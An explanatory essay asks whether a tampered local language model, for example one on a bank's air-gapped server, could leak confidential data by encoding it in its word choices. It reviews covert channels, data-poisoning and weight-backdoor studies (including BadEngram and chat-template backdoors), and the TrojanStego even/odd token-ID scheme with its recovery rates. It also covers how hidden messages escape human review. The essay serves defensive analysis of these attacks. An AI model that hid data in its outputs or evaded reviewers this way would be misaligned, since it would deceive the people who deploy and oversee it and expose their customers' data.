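# Can a locally hosted language model leak data through ordinary-looking outputs?

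## Local models, air gaps and covert channels

A local language model runs on machines that its user's organisation controls. Organisations use local models mainly to keep confidential material away from outside companies. Some also put the machine behind an air gap, meaning that it has no network connection to the outside world.

Suppose a bank downloads a model, installs it on an isolated server and lets staff paste in customer files when they want a draft of a public letter. Staff check the drafts and send them out. If someone tampered with the model before the bank downloaded it, the wording of a letter could encode an account number from the files. Only a reader who knew the encoding rule would notice, and that reader could be an outsider who has never been near the server.

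Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) consider much the same situation in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*. An attacker trains a model to hide part of its prompt in its output, an institution unknowingly uses that model for public communications, and the attacker reads the hidden part from the published text. They built such models in the laboratory, with four-letter secrets, by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. Fine-tuning can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden in normal use and may need a trigger.

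The Bank of Korea has a system similar to the one in the bank example. In January 2026 it launched BOKI, an assistant it developed with the internet company Naver. BOKI runs on an internal network that, according to Digital Today, has no link to external networks. The outlet described this arrangement as "blocking concerns about data leaks at the source". That is true of leaks over a network, but The Star's *BoK becomes first central bank to use in-house AI* (2026) lists translating publications among BOKI's functions, so some of what BOKI writes is for readers outside the bank. Neither outlet reports a leak through such text.

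Claims that a system is isolated also go out of date quickly. 류 (2026) reports in *한은, 전 직원 'AI 활용 업무망' 전환…외부 전송 파일 원본도 남긴다* that, in July 2026, the Bank of Korea was giving all staff a set-up in which one PC reaches both the internal and the external network. In exchange, the bank would automatically store the original of every file that staff send outside. Korea's financial authorities announced in November that they would phase out the network-separation rules in force for financial firms since 2013, according to Park (2026) in *Fighting AI with AI*.

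### How a local model produces text

The term "the model" usually covers three things: the weights, the inference software and an application. The weights are numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, and they come as one or more very large files. They do nothing until inference software, such as llama.cpp or vLLM, loads them and computes the output. An application, such as a chat window or a word processor plug-in, then shows the output to a person. It may also store conversations, open files or run code.

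A fault in any of the three can expose data. PromptArmor's *Local models do not stop data exfiltration* describes one in the chat window of Ollama, a popular program for running local models. The window rendered raw HTML from the model's output, so a reply could make the user's machine contact an outside address. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, concludes that the weakness lies in the software around the model and not in the generation of text. That conclusion fits the attacks it considers, which rely on prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. But it does not fit the case of Westphal and colleagues, where the weights themselves have been tampered with and even a chat window with no faults would display the hidden message along with the letter.

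The room for a hidden message comes from the way a model writes. It produces one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the inference software feeds in all the text so far, including the prompt, and computes a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, in the simplest case by the formula

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

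where sᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then picks a token, either the most probable one or the winner of a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and starts the next step.

In an invented example, a model that has written "Thank you for your" gives "letter" a probability of 40%, "message" 30% and "enquiry" 20%, with the remaining 10% spread over thousands of other tokens. Any of the three words would make a good letter, and nobody reading the finished text can tell why the model chose one over the others. A model that hasn't been tampered with chooses at random according to these probabilities, so the choice means nothing. According to Westphal and colleagues, the core of the vulnerability is that a prompt usually has many probable and sensible continuations, and a tampered model can use the choice among them to carry data.

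### Why organisations host models themselves

When staff use a hosted service, every prompt goes to the provider's computers, and the provider may keep it. With a local model, no third party has to process the data, so the customer is no longer exposed to a breach at the provider or a contract that lets it retain prompts. PromptArmor, though sceptical, counts this as the primary benefit. Local hosting can also satisfy rules that require data to stay in a particular country.

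Companies that sell to banks make the same case. Bacudo's *Farsight & Ornn bring AI compute in-house for banks* (2026) reports on a product that lets banks run models over internal documents without sending those documents to outside providers. It also gives a commercial motive, since relying on a few hosted services exposes a bank to their prices, capacity limits and product decisions. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* (2026) likewise cites both lower cloud costs and reduced exposure of sensitive data.

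An organisation that keeps its data in-house by hosting a model also becomes responsible for securing the systems that run the model. PromptArmor lists malware inside model files among the risks the organisation takes on.

Most local models start as open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for releases that add the training data and code. The difference matters to a bank that wants to know what it has installed, because it gets the weights without a full record of how they were produced. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

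Choosing a local model no longer means giving up much quality. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo as the strongest American one. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was at the level the best public proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came out in August, and Thinking Machines, PrismML and Sarvam have released smaller models that run on a laptop or a single chip.

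"Open-weight" and "local" are different properties. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. The 79% doesn't measure local use, because many hosted services also offer open-weight models. BOKI is an example of the reverse. It runs on the Bank of Korea's own network, but its underlying model is HyperCLOVA X, which The Asia Business Daily identifies as Naver's. The Bank of Korea got its model from a supplier it knows, whereas the bank in the example downloaded a file from the internet.

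### Exfiltration, covert channels, side channels and steganography

Exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of data out of an organisation by any route, covert or not. For example, a clerk who takes the customer list home on a memory stick exfiltrates it.

A covert channel is a way for a cooperating sender to pass information through something not meant to carry it. For example, two programs on one computer could use a covert channel even if the computer's rules forbid them to communicate. One program runs a heavy computation for a second to signal a 1 and idles for a second to signal a 0. The other measures how the machine slows down and speeds up, and records the bits.

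A side channel is an unintended trace, such as timing, from which an observer infers information without a cooperating sender. Someone who times a server's replies and guesses from a long delay that the answer was long is using a side channel, even if no program on the server is designed to leak information.

Steganography hides a message inside an ordinary-looking one so that nobody notices it, whereas encryption hides what a message says but leaves it obvious that there is a secret. The bank's letter uses steganography for exfiltration, by hiding an account number in its wording. The letter is also a covert channel, because the tampered model cooperates and a letter about opening hours is not meant to carry account numbers.

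### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who gives data to a service program that belongs to someone else. The customer can stop the program from touching any other data, but it may still do its job badly or pass the customer's data to its owner. Bad work leaves evidence in the form of wrong answers, while a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

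Lampson's examples of leaks begin with crude ones, such as a program that writes the data into a file in its owner's directory. A subtler program encodes the data in the bill, since the program's owner has to receive a copy. Lampson thought that strict rules on the form of bills could cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" and that cutting it to zero would take much more. An even subtler program signals by varying its load on the machine, as in the example of the two programs above. The signal is noisy, but suitable coding gets the data through as long as the effect is not zero.

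In the bank's case, the model is the service program, whoever tampered with it is the owner, and the letter takes the place of the bill. Like the bill, the letter has to be sent out, but it is far longer.

Lampson's remedies apply only partly to local language models. He required a confined program to have no memory from one call to the next. A model with fixed weights meets that condition, but an application that saves old conversations does not. He also considered total isolation, under which the program may call no other program, and rejected it as impractical. For outputs that must leave, he proposed masking, in which the customer determines their contents. Masking works for a bill, because the customer can compute the right amount from published prices, but not for a letter written by a model, because a bank that could specify every word in advance would not need the model. Staff who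 edit a draft control only some of its wording.

Lampson used "covert" more narrowly than researchers do today. He applied it only to channels not intended for information transfer at all, such as the load on the system, and classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel. By that standard, a hidden message in a letter abuses a legitimate channel. Language model researchers, including Westphal and colleagues, call it a covert channel, a wider sense of the term that dates from the 1980s.

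### The prisoners' problem

In 1984, Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, gave the best-known illustration of a covert channel in the wider sense. Two accomplices are held in separate cells. The warden lets them exchange messages on condition that he can read every one, and he expects them to plan an escape. They therefore have to hide their plan in messages that look innocent. Simmons called this hidden way of communicating a subliminal channel.

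Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traced the idea to systems for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. In these systems, a party called the host passes coded messages between two others. The host has the key to decode them and can confirm that each contains exactly what everyone agreed it should. Simmons saw that the sender could cheat if every message had two coded forms that decoded to the same text. The sender would use one form to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The host would decode either form and find the expected text, while the receiver, who knows how to produce both forms, would see which one was used and read the 0 or 1. Simmons also called this a "side" channel, though that term now refers to leaks without a cooperating sender.

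Inspection fails here because the host checks the content, which is correct, while the sender hides the bit in the choice between two equivalent forms. A language model can make the same kind of choice whenever two wordings would serve equally well. The staff who approve the bank's letters are in the host's position, but they are even less likely to notice a hidden message because they have no reason to suspect anybody.

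*Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) describes a way to hide bits in ordinary prose, in which a sentence with an odd number of words stands for 1 and one with an even number stands for 0. For example, a letter to a customer might read, "Thank you for your application. We will reply within ten days. Please keep this letter safe." The sentences have five, six and five words, so the letter encodes 101. Removing the word "safe" changes the message to 100, and the customer would not notice the difference.

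The hidden message, here three bits long, is the payload. The secret rule or number that lets the receiver read it is the key. Schneier himself objects that the word-count scheme has no key beyond the method, so anyone who learns the method can read every message. Researchers who test better schemes usually report exact recovery, the share of outputs from which the receiver reads every bit of the payload correctly. An important figure for detectors is the false-positive rate, the share of innocent outputs or models that a detector flags.

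### Recited training data and stolen models

One problem that is easy to confuse with this one is that language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word. This exposes material the model was trained on, usually before the bank downloaded it, and can happen without an attacker. In the case of the letters, the confidential data are in the prompt. The two problems are more alike when an organisation trains a model further on its own records, as the Bank of Korea and Naver plan to do with BOKI. Such a model could reveal internal records to an employee who has no right to see them.

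Model theft, the copying of a model's weights, matters a great deal to a company like Naver, whose weights are a product. A bank that runs a freely downloadable model has little to lose unless it has trained its copy on its own records, since anyone can download the original file.

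## What a leak requires and who could cause it

The bank's letter leaks an account number only if all six of these premises hold:

1. Something on the sending side makes the output carry hidden data.
2. The secret is in what the model reads.
3. The output leaves room for choice.
4. The output reaches an outsider.
5. The outsider can decode it.
6. Nobody detects the hidden message or disrupts it.

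A leak requires all six premises to hold, so it is no more likely than the least likely premise. Leaks aren't necessarily improbable, though, because the premises are not independent. Anyone who tampers with a model on purpose will choose a code they can read and aim the model at people who write to outsiders, which makes the fourth and fifth premises more likely to hold.

### Objections to each premise

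A bank can reasonably doubt the first premise if its model comes from a well-known, honest developer and it runs the developer's own file. Many people instead run a copy that a stranger has edited. *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a warning from the security company ProjectDiscovery that any open model with edited weights can carry a backdoor. ProjectDiscovery's main example is the "abliterated" model, from which someone has removed the ability to refuse requests. Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, hosts abliterated copies of most popular open-weight models. If the bank's model and software are clean and nothing else prompts the model to hide data, the choice of words in a letter contains no hidden data for an outsider to decode.

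The second premise fails when the secret never enters the prompt. A model that drafts letters from public information has nothing confidential to leak, although an application can add saved conversations or internal documents to the prompt without the user noticing. A more serious objection is that secrets in real files aren't labelled. Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) built the attack in *TrojanStego*, and Westphal and colleagues later refined it, but both groups used four-letter secrets that the prompt explicitly labelled. In the bank's case, a tampered model would have to pick an unlabelled account number out of a customer file.

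Some tasks have only one right output. If staff use a model to copy a date from a form into a database, any other output looks like a mistake. Strict instructions also make a message harder to hide, because the instructions and the message both restrict which tokens the model can choose. Meier and colleagues found that their tampered models' performance dropped most on a benchmark of precise instructions about the output, and they suspect that this restriction was the cause. Even a yes-or-no answer can carry one bit, though, if the attacker accepts that some answers will be wrong. The third premise fails completely only when the input determines the output, as it does for the date.

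The fourth premise is false for internal notes and summaries that never leave the building. For text that does leave, Meier and colleagues describe two ways an attacker could obtain it. The attacker could send staff an ordinary email and wait for a reply drafted with the model, or read published documents such as company reports. Neither requires a break-in. The attacker must know which organisations use the model, and public downloads don't produce a list of users. But Meier and colleagues note that users sometimes identify themselves when they request access to a restricted download.

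The second and fourth premises also have to hold for the same text. An outsider can't get a secret from an internal memo they never see, or from a public letter that the model wrote without seeing anything confidential. A bank could therefore use one installation for customer files and another for public correspondence. This would stop the leak even if both copies of the model were tampered with, as long as nobody moved material between them.

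To decode a message, the outsider needs the key and usually the exact wording. In tests by Meier and colleagues, the receiver recovered a 32-bit secret exactly from a single output at most 87% of the time, and it knew which texts to examine and what kind of secret to expect. A real attacker might have hundreds of letters from the bank, not know which ones the model had drafted, and recover a number without knowing whose it was. These difficulties make the attack less useful but don't rule it out. Whoever altered the weights also chose the code, so the fifth premise does little to stop them. It is a much stronger barrier against a model that starts hiding data by itself, because no outsider would know the code.

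As for the sixth premise, staff at the bank read every letter before it goes out. Meier and colleagues describe their models as able to evade human detection, but annotators in their study who looked at single texts judged about four in five correctly, helped by odd spellings and capital letters. However, the annotators knew that some of the texts came from a tampered model, and the bank's staff have no such warning. Staff may still defeat the attack by accident, because an employee who rewrites half a letter that sounds stiff also destroys much of any data encoded in the original wording.

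### Four possible senders

The first premise doesn't specify the "something on the sending side." It could be any of four things, and an air gap affects some of them more than others.

| Sender | What it needs | What an air gap changes |
|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | Someone who poisons the training data or edits the model before the organisation installs it | Very little, if the data leave in text that staff send out |
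| Altered inference software | Someone who changes the program, or a file that it runs, before installation or in an update | The software cannot send data over a network and has to hide them in the output |
| Instructions injected through documents | A hostile document that the model reads and obeys | Links and images can no longer contact the outside, but the document can still get in |
| An unaltered model acting on its own | A tendency to leak, and an outsider who knows the code | The model cannot contact anyone directly, but its text may still leave |

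An air gap gives the least protection against altered weights, because the attacker does all the work before the file reaches the isolated server and afterwards only has to read the bank's letters. It is most useful against injected instructions, since these attacks often rely on the user's machine fetching something from the internet, as in the Ollama case that PromptArmor described.

The four can also overlap. For example, a hostile document could contain the trigger for a backdoor in the weights. Distinguishing them still helps a defender, because a bank that checks its weights doesn't learn whether its software or incoming mail is safe.

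### Poisoned training data

An attacker can tamper with a model's weights before the model exists by poisoning its training data. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. The attacker can publish documents that teach a model some unwanted behaviour and hope that a developer collects them.

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on this kind of attack up to then, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). In the main runs, each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the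 largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times.

The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without training the models further for a particular task. They measured it by perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

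The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on all four model sizes with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as this attack used.

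Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Whether the backdoor worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These results make it more plausible that an outsider could plant something in a large model, but producing gibberish on cue is much simpler than the leak in the bank's letter. In its account of the study, Anthropic writes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety training than to produce gibberish. Hiding part of a prompt in fluent text is probably harder still. Meier and colleagues taught their models to do it, but they used hundreds of thousands of purpose-made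 examples and had full control of the fine-tuning. The poisoning study did not attempt it.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. This is plausible, since Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Anthropic nevertheless regards access to the training data as the main obstacle, more than the number of documents needed, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

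Souly and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor would survive post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a raw model into a useful assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor would survive post-training in three small models of up to 4 billion parameters. He poisoned 0.1% of the training text and then used a clean process to turn each model into an agent, which is a model that can run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived, and when the trigger was present, the largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time.

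Zhang showed that poisoned data in the first stage of training can still cause damage after a clean second stage. His success rate rose with model size, so larger models may be more vulnerable. However, he planted an instruction to run a command rather than a code for hiding text. On an isolated machine, such a command could destroy or alter files but could not send them over a network.

### BadEngram and other edited models

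It is easier to edit a finished model and upload the result. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a coding model that one person trained over a weekend to insert backdoors into some of the code it writes. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports that Microsoft changed as few as six neurons, out of the vast number of these small computing units in a model, to plant backdoors that made agents execute commands. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, also at Microsoft, warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that attackers can hijack coding agents through poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights.

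BadEngram is a more elaborate example. Pillar Security (2026), a company that sells protection for AI systems, announced it with researchers from Fujitsu on 13 October. The attack targets gated memory, a large table of learned values that forms part of the weights in some recent open-weight models. The model uses the last few tokens of the text to look up entries in the table. If those entries contribute a value v, the model adds roughly α × v to its internal state, where α is a number between 0 and 1 called the gate. The entries therefore have little effect when the gate is near 0.

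In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) first tested the attack on a purpose-built model with only 14.2 million parameters, which had to choose the right tool from five. After they altered its memory, the model chose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time with a trigger present and 0.1% of the time without it. To check whether the backdoor ran through the memory, they forced the gates shut while the trigger was present, and the success rate fell to 0.32%.

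They then modified Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They changed 32.8 million parameters, or 0.019% of the total, all in the part that controls how the memory feeds into the rest of the model, and left the memory table unchanged. The planted behaviour was to stop refusing harmful requests when a meaningless trigger phrase appeared.

The researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each of two sets of harmful requests. On the first set, of 115 requests, the altered model complied with 47.8% when the trigger was present and 0.9% when it was absent. On the second, of 50 requests, the figures were 64.0% and zero. The model also stayed useful, answering 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original.

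Neither experiment made a model leak data. The backdoor in the large model failed on a third to a half of the requests, even with the trigger. Refusal is also unusually easy to remove; ProjectDiscovery, in the passage Schneier quotes, calls abliteration a cheap fine-tune. BadEngram is therefore weak evidence that someone could fit a code for hidden messages into such a small part of a model.

A bank that compared only the main body of the altered Qwen model's weights with the developer's original would have found no difference. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that compares the relevant files, including those that hold the memory, with a list signed by the publisher, and it rejected the altered model. This check cannot help if the publisher signed a file that was already malicious. Pillar Security advises particular care with models that someone has converted, compressed or repackaged,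 and with those from third-party sites.

### Software, documents and unaltered models

An attacker can also tamper with a model without changing its weights. Many local models come in a file format called GGUF, which packs the weights together with a chat template, a short piece of code that arranges the conversation before the model reads it. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the template, so that it added hidden instructions to the model's input when a trigger phrase appeared in the conversation. Pillar Security reports that the two companies behind the study tested this on eighteen open models and four inference programs. The attacker only needs a victim to download the repackaged file, and doesn't need access to training or control of the victim's machines.

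A template can only change what the model reads. Somebody who altered the inference software would have far more power, because that software picks each token. It also supplies the random numbers used to pick them, which can serve as another channel. According to Westphal and colleagues, most earlier research on hiding messages with language models assumed this kind of control over text generation. They note that such methods do not persist across deployments. If the bank installs a clean copy of the software, the channel is gone, whereas a channel built into the model's weights remains in any program that runs them.

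Model files can also contain ordinary malware, which runs when a program loads the file. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes this malware from a backdoor that the model has learned. A learned backdoor consists only of numbers, so it contains no code for a virus scanner to recognise. A bank that scans its downloads for malware has therefore not checked for the attack that Meier and colleagues describe.

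Injected instructions require no tampering, only a document that the model reads and obeys. A bank's staff paste in emails from customers, and any customer can write whatever they like in an email. Meier and colleagues therefore go too far when they call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can manipulate the input of a model used internally. The attacker in their own scenario emails staff to provoke a reply, and could just as well put instructions in those emails. However, an injected instruction is less dependable than altered weights, because the model may ignore it, staff may see it, and it works only while the document is in the model's context.

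The fourth sender is an unaltered model that hides data without an attacker telling it to. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) argue in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* that a language model can encode information in its output and recover it when that output comes back as input. Their claim is about what models can do, not whether they tend to smuggle out a bank's data. In their account, the model also reads the hidden information itself. To leak the account number, the bank's model would need an outsider who understood its encoding, and without an attacker nobody has arranged for one.

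### Demonstrations and incidents

When Meier and colleagues published in 2025, they knew of no deployed model that leaked data in the way they describe. Meier's and Westphal's teams each planted hidden-message channels in their own copies of open models and supplied the secrets themselves.

The work on backdoors also consists of demonstrations. Fogel and colleagues do not claim that anyone has used BadEngram to exploit a deployed system. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not show that their backdoors survive realistic post-training. BadSeek was an experiment that its maker announced openly.

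The closest thing to a real case involves a hosted service. Meier and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which Rehberger extracted personal data from Microsoft's Copilot by having it write the data in invisible characters. Copilot was a commercial product, but Rehberger was showing that the attack was possible, and used malicious prompts instead of altered weights. Unlike the bank's letter, Copilot's output did not hide the data in its wording.

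The lack of a known incident is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful hidden message goes unnoticed and an organisation that discovered one might keep quiet. Such leaks may also be rare. An attacker who can get a tampered file installed on a machine with an internet connection has simpler options, such as malware that copies documents straight to a server. Hiding a few characters in a letter is worth the trouble mainly when the victim has closed off those options, and relatively few organisations run their models on air-gapped machines.

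## Hiding a message in the choice of words

The bank's letter can hide an account number because English usually offers several ways to say the same thing. Take the sentence "We received your letter and will reply soon." The writer could put "got" for "received" and "respond" for "reply" without changing the meaning. If the sender and the receiver agree beforehand that the first word of each pair stands for 0 and the second for 1, the four versions of the sentence carry four different messages:

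| Hidden bits | Sentence |
|---|---|
| 00 | We received your letter and will reply soon. |
| 01 | We received your letter and will respond soon. |
| 10 | We got your letter and will reply soon. |
| 11 | We got your letter and will respond soon. |

A customer sees only one of the four versions, and any of them would look normal. The receiver sees the same version but knows the agreement, which is the key. Under a different key, such as one where "got" stands for 0, the same sentence gives a different message. Each additional pair of synonyms doubles the number of versions and so adds one bit.

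A language model scores its whole vocabulary at every step, so the sender does not need a list of synonyms. The sender only needs a rule that assigns each token to a 0 group or a 1 group. In the earlier example, "letter", "message" and "enquiry" were all likely to follow "Thank you for your". If the rule puts "letter" and "enquiry" in the 0 group and "message" in the 1 group, the sender can transmit either bit at this step and still write a good letter. The next token carries the next bit, and the receiver reads the hidden message by looking up each token's group in order.

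### How many words would fit

The method works poorly where only one word fits. In a letter about British tax, a model that has written "the United" will give nearly all the probability to "Kingdom". If "Kingdom" is in the wrong group for the next bit, the sender has to use a word that fits badly or accept an error in the hidden message.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how much choice models really have. They used a quantity called the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens. In simplified form it is

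B = exp((H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) / n), with Hₜ = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where n is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability of token i at step t. Hₜ, the entropy, is 0 when a single token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. If two tokens are equally probable at every step, B is 2. If one has 95% and the other 5%, B is only about 1.2.

The researchers compared raw models with the assistants developers made from them. Post-training cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its original value. In some cases, it fell from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. The branching factor also tended to decline as a text went on.

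A bank would use an assistant model, so these measurements weaken the argument of Westphal and colleagues that a prompt usually has many probable continuations. They don't refute it, because the branching factor is an average, and a letter with long predictable stretches can still contain many places where several words are likely. An attacker can also fine-tune the model to pick tokens that the original would almost never have picked. This makes room for a message even where the original had little choice, but it makes the text stranger.

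### Senders who cooperate

Early work on hiding messages with language models was meant for people who wanted to hide their own messages. *Generating Steganographic Text with LSTMs* (Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki, 2017) describes two people using an email or messaging service that reads its customers' messages. Encrypting a few messages would draw attention to them, especially under an authoritarian government, so the two disguise them as ordinary text. They share a key that divides the vocabulary at random into groups. The sender's software then restricts the model, an older type of neural network called an LSTM, to words from the group that matches the next bits of the hidden message.

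The text got worse as the amount of hidden data grew. Fang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 135 for tweets from their unrestricted model, 191 with one hidden bit per word, 381 with two bits and 833 with three. One tweet with two bits per word reads "i would rather marry a regular sunday!!" Exempting the ten most common tokens from carrying data improved the text. At the one-bit setting, this lowered perplexity from 191 to 171, but the average word then carried only 0.65 bits.

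Today's models write far better than that LSTM, but the more important difference for the bank is what enforces the rule. In the 2017 scheme, the sender's software does, so every token that carries data is in the right group, whatever probabilities the model assigns. The bank's staff use ordinary software and don't know there is a message, so the rule has to be in the model's weights. The model has to pick out the secret from the prompt, keep track of which bit comes next and give a high probability to suitable words from the right group. It learns to do this only approximately, so the receiver sometimes misreads the secret.

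### TrojanStego

Meier and colleagues extended the 2017 scheme to models that hide data without their users' knowledge. They made the attack, TrojanStego, public in May 2025 and published it that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. In their scenario, the attacker fine-tunes a popular open-weight model and uploads it to a site such as Hugging Face as an improved version for tasks such as answering email or summarising documents. The altered model has the same architecture as the original and runs in the same software, so installing it looks normal. Unlike many backdoors, it needs no trigger and encodes secrets as part of its normal work.

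The researchers altered two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral's Ministral. Each secret had four letters, which took up 32 bits at the usual eight bits per letter.

The grouping rule used only each token's number in the model's vocabulary. Even numbers stood for 0 and odd numbers for 1. The letter "o", for example, is 01101111 in ASCII, so an answer hiding a secret that begins with "o" should start with an even-numbered token, then two odd ones and another even one. The first 32 tokens of an answer, or roughly two dozen words, can hold the whole secret.

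To teach the models this behavior, Meier and colleagues first generated many example answers using software that forced each token into the right group, much as in the 2017 scheme. They then fine-tuned the models on those answers. A modest amount of further fine-tuning on clean text erased the behavior, but a bank that runs a model exactly as downloaded would not do this further fine-tuning.

They also tested a scheme without fixed groups, in which one bit value called for the most probable token and the other for a less probable one. To read the message, the receiver has to recompute the model's probabilities, which depend on the prompt, including the secret in it. In early experiments, a receiver who knew everything in the prompt except the secret did no better than chance, so the scheme could only deliver a secret to somebody who already had it. With fixed groups, the receiver needs only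 the text and the rule.

### How often the secret got through

The figures in the table are for exact recovery of a secret from a single answer. None of the secrets in these tests had appeared in training. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Requests seen in training | New requests |
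|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Full | 87.4% | 56.1% |
| Llama | LoRA | 89.9% | 26.7% |
| Ministral | Full | 78.0% | 59.7% |
| Ministral | LoRA | 65.9% | 15.2% |

In their abstract, Meier and colleagues report 87% accuracy on "held-out prompts", but their detailed results show that only the secrets were new and that the model had seen the requests in training. They consider such requests the closest match to a real attack, because an attacker knows what task the model is for. That may hold for a model with one fixed job and one standard instruction. The bank's staff would type different instructions and paste in a different file each time, so the last column is probably the better guide to what an attacker could expect there.

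With the fully fine-tuned Ministral on new requests, the receiver read 92.1% of individual bits correctly and recovered all 32 bits in 59.7% of answers. If errors had struck each bit independently, it would have recovered all 32 in only about 7% of answers (0.921³² ≈ 0.07), so the errors must have been concentrated in a minority of answers. Those answers had about six wrong bits each on average, compared with about two in Llama's faulty answers.

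Because of this pattern, the receiver gains a lot from seeing several answers that hide the same secret. The receiver takes the most common value at each position, so 101, 100 and 101 give 101. With a majority vote over three answers, exact recovery for the fully fine-tuned Ministral rose from 78% to 97%, and for Llama it reached 100%. These figures again apply to requests seen in training. In the bank's case, the attacker would need three letters that hide the same account number and would need to know that they belong together.

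Labeling the secret "Password" or "Secret" instead of "Key", or adding unrelated text before the prompt, did little harm. But when Meier and colleagues put the secret in the middle of a long passage from a Wikipedia article, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71%, where guessing gives 50%. Secrets longer than 32 bits also came through less reliably.

Of all the tests, the buried secret most resembles an account number in a customer file. Meier and colleagues call its 71% bit accuracy "still a high rate", given that training had not covered this situation, but they do not report how often the whole secret was recovered. If errors were independent, a receiver would read all 32 bits correctly in about one answer in 60,000. The real rate is probably higher because errors cluster, but an average answer would still have about nine wrong bits, which makes the number useless to a thief. An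 attacker might do better by training a model on secrets in varied positions, as Meier and colleagues expect, but they did not test this.

### What the model loses

A tampered model is only a threat if people want to use it. Meier and colleagues compared their models' scores on five standard benchmarks with those of the originals. The fully fine-tuned Llama scored 11.3% lower on tests of difficult reasoning and professional knowledge, but slightly higher on graduate-level science questions (0.3%) and on reasoning about long stories (0.9%).

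Performance dropped most on the benchmark for following precise instructions, where Llama lost up to 19.4% and Ministral up to 55.3%. A bank that wanted letters in its house style might well get annoyed with a Ministral this degraded and go back to the original. It might also blame the poor results on careless fine-tuning, which is common among models that strangers share online. To see that something was wrong, the bank would have to run the same tests on the original, and an attacker could choose a specialised task for which few people have a good test.

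The tampered models also wrote shorter answers. Ministral's average length fell from 176 tokens to 70 after full fine-tuning, and Llama's from 235 to 147. Meier and colleagues explain that they had limited the length of the training examples to save resources.

### Whether readers notice

The claim that the models can evade human detection is based on a small experiment. Meier and colleagues recruited three annotators from the staff of a university research group that one of the researchers belonged to. In one part, the annotators saw 100 pairs of answers, each pair responding to a single request, and had to say which one came from a tampered model. In the other, they judged 200 answers one at a time, half of them from tampered models. The annotators' majority vote determined the result for each item.

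| Task | Ministral | Llama | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the tampered answer from a pair | 86% | 91% | 50% |
| Judge a single answer | 80% | 79% | 50% |

These annotators did notice, which contradicts the claim in the abstract, at least for readers who know what to look for. Their instructions listed possible signs of a tampered model, including unusual words, less natural language and subtle patterns in its sentences.

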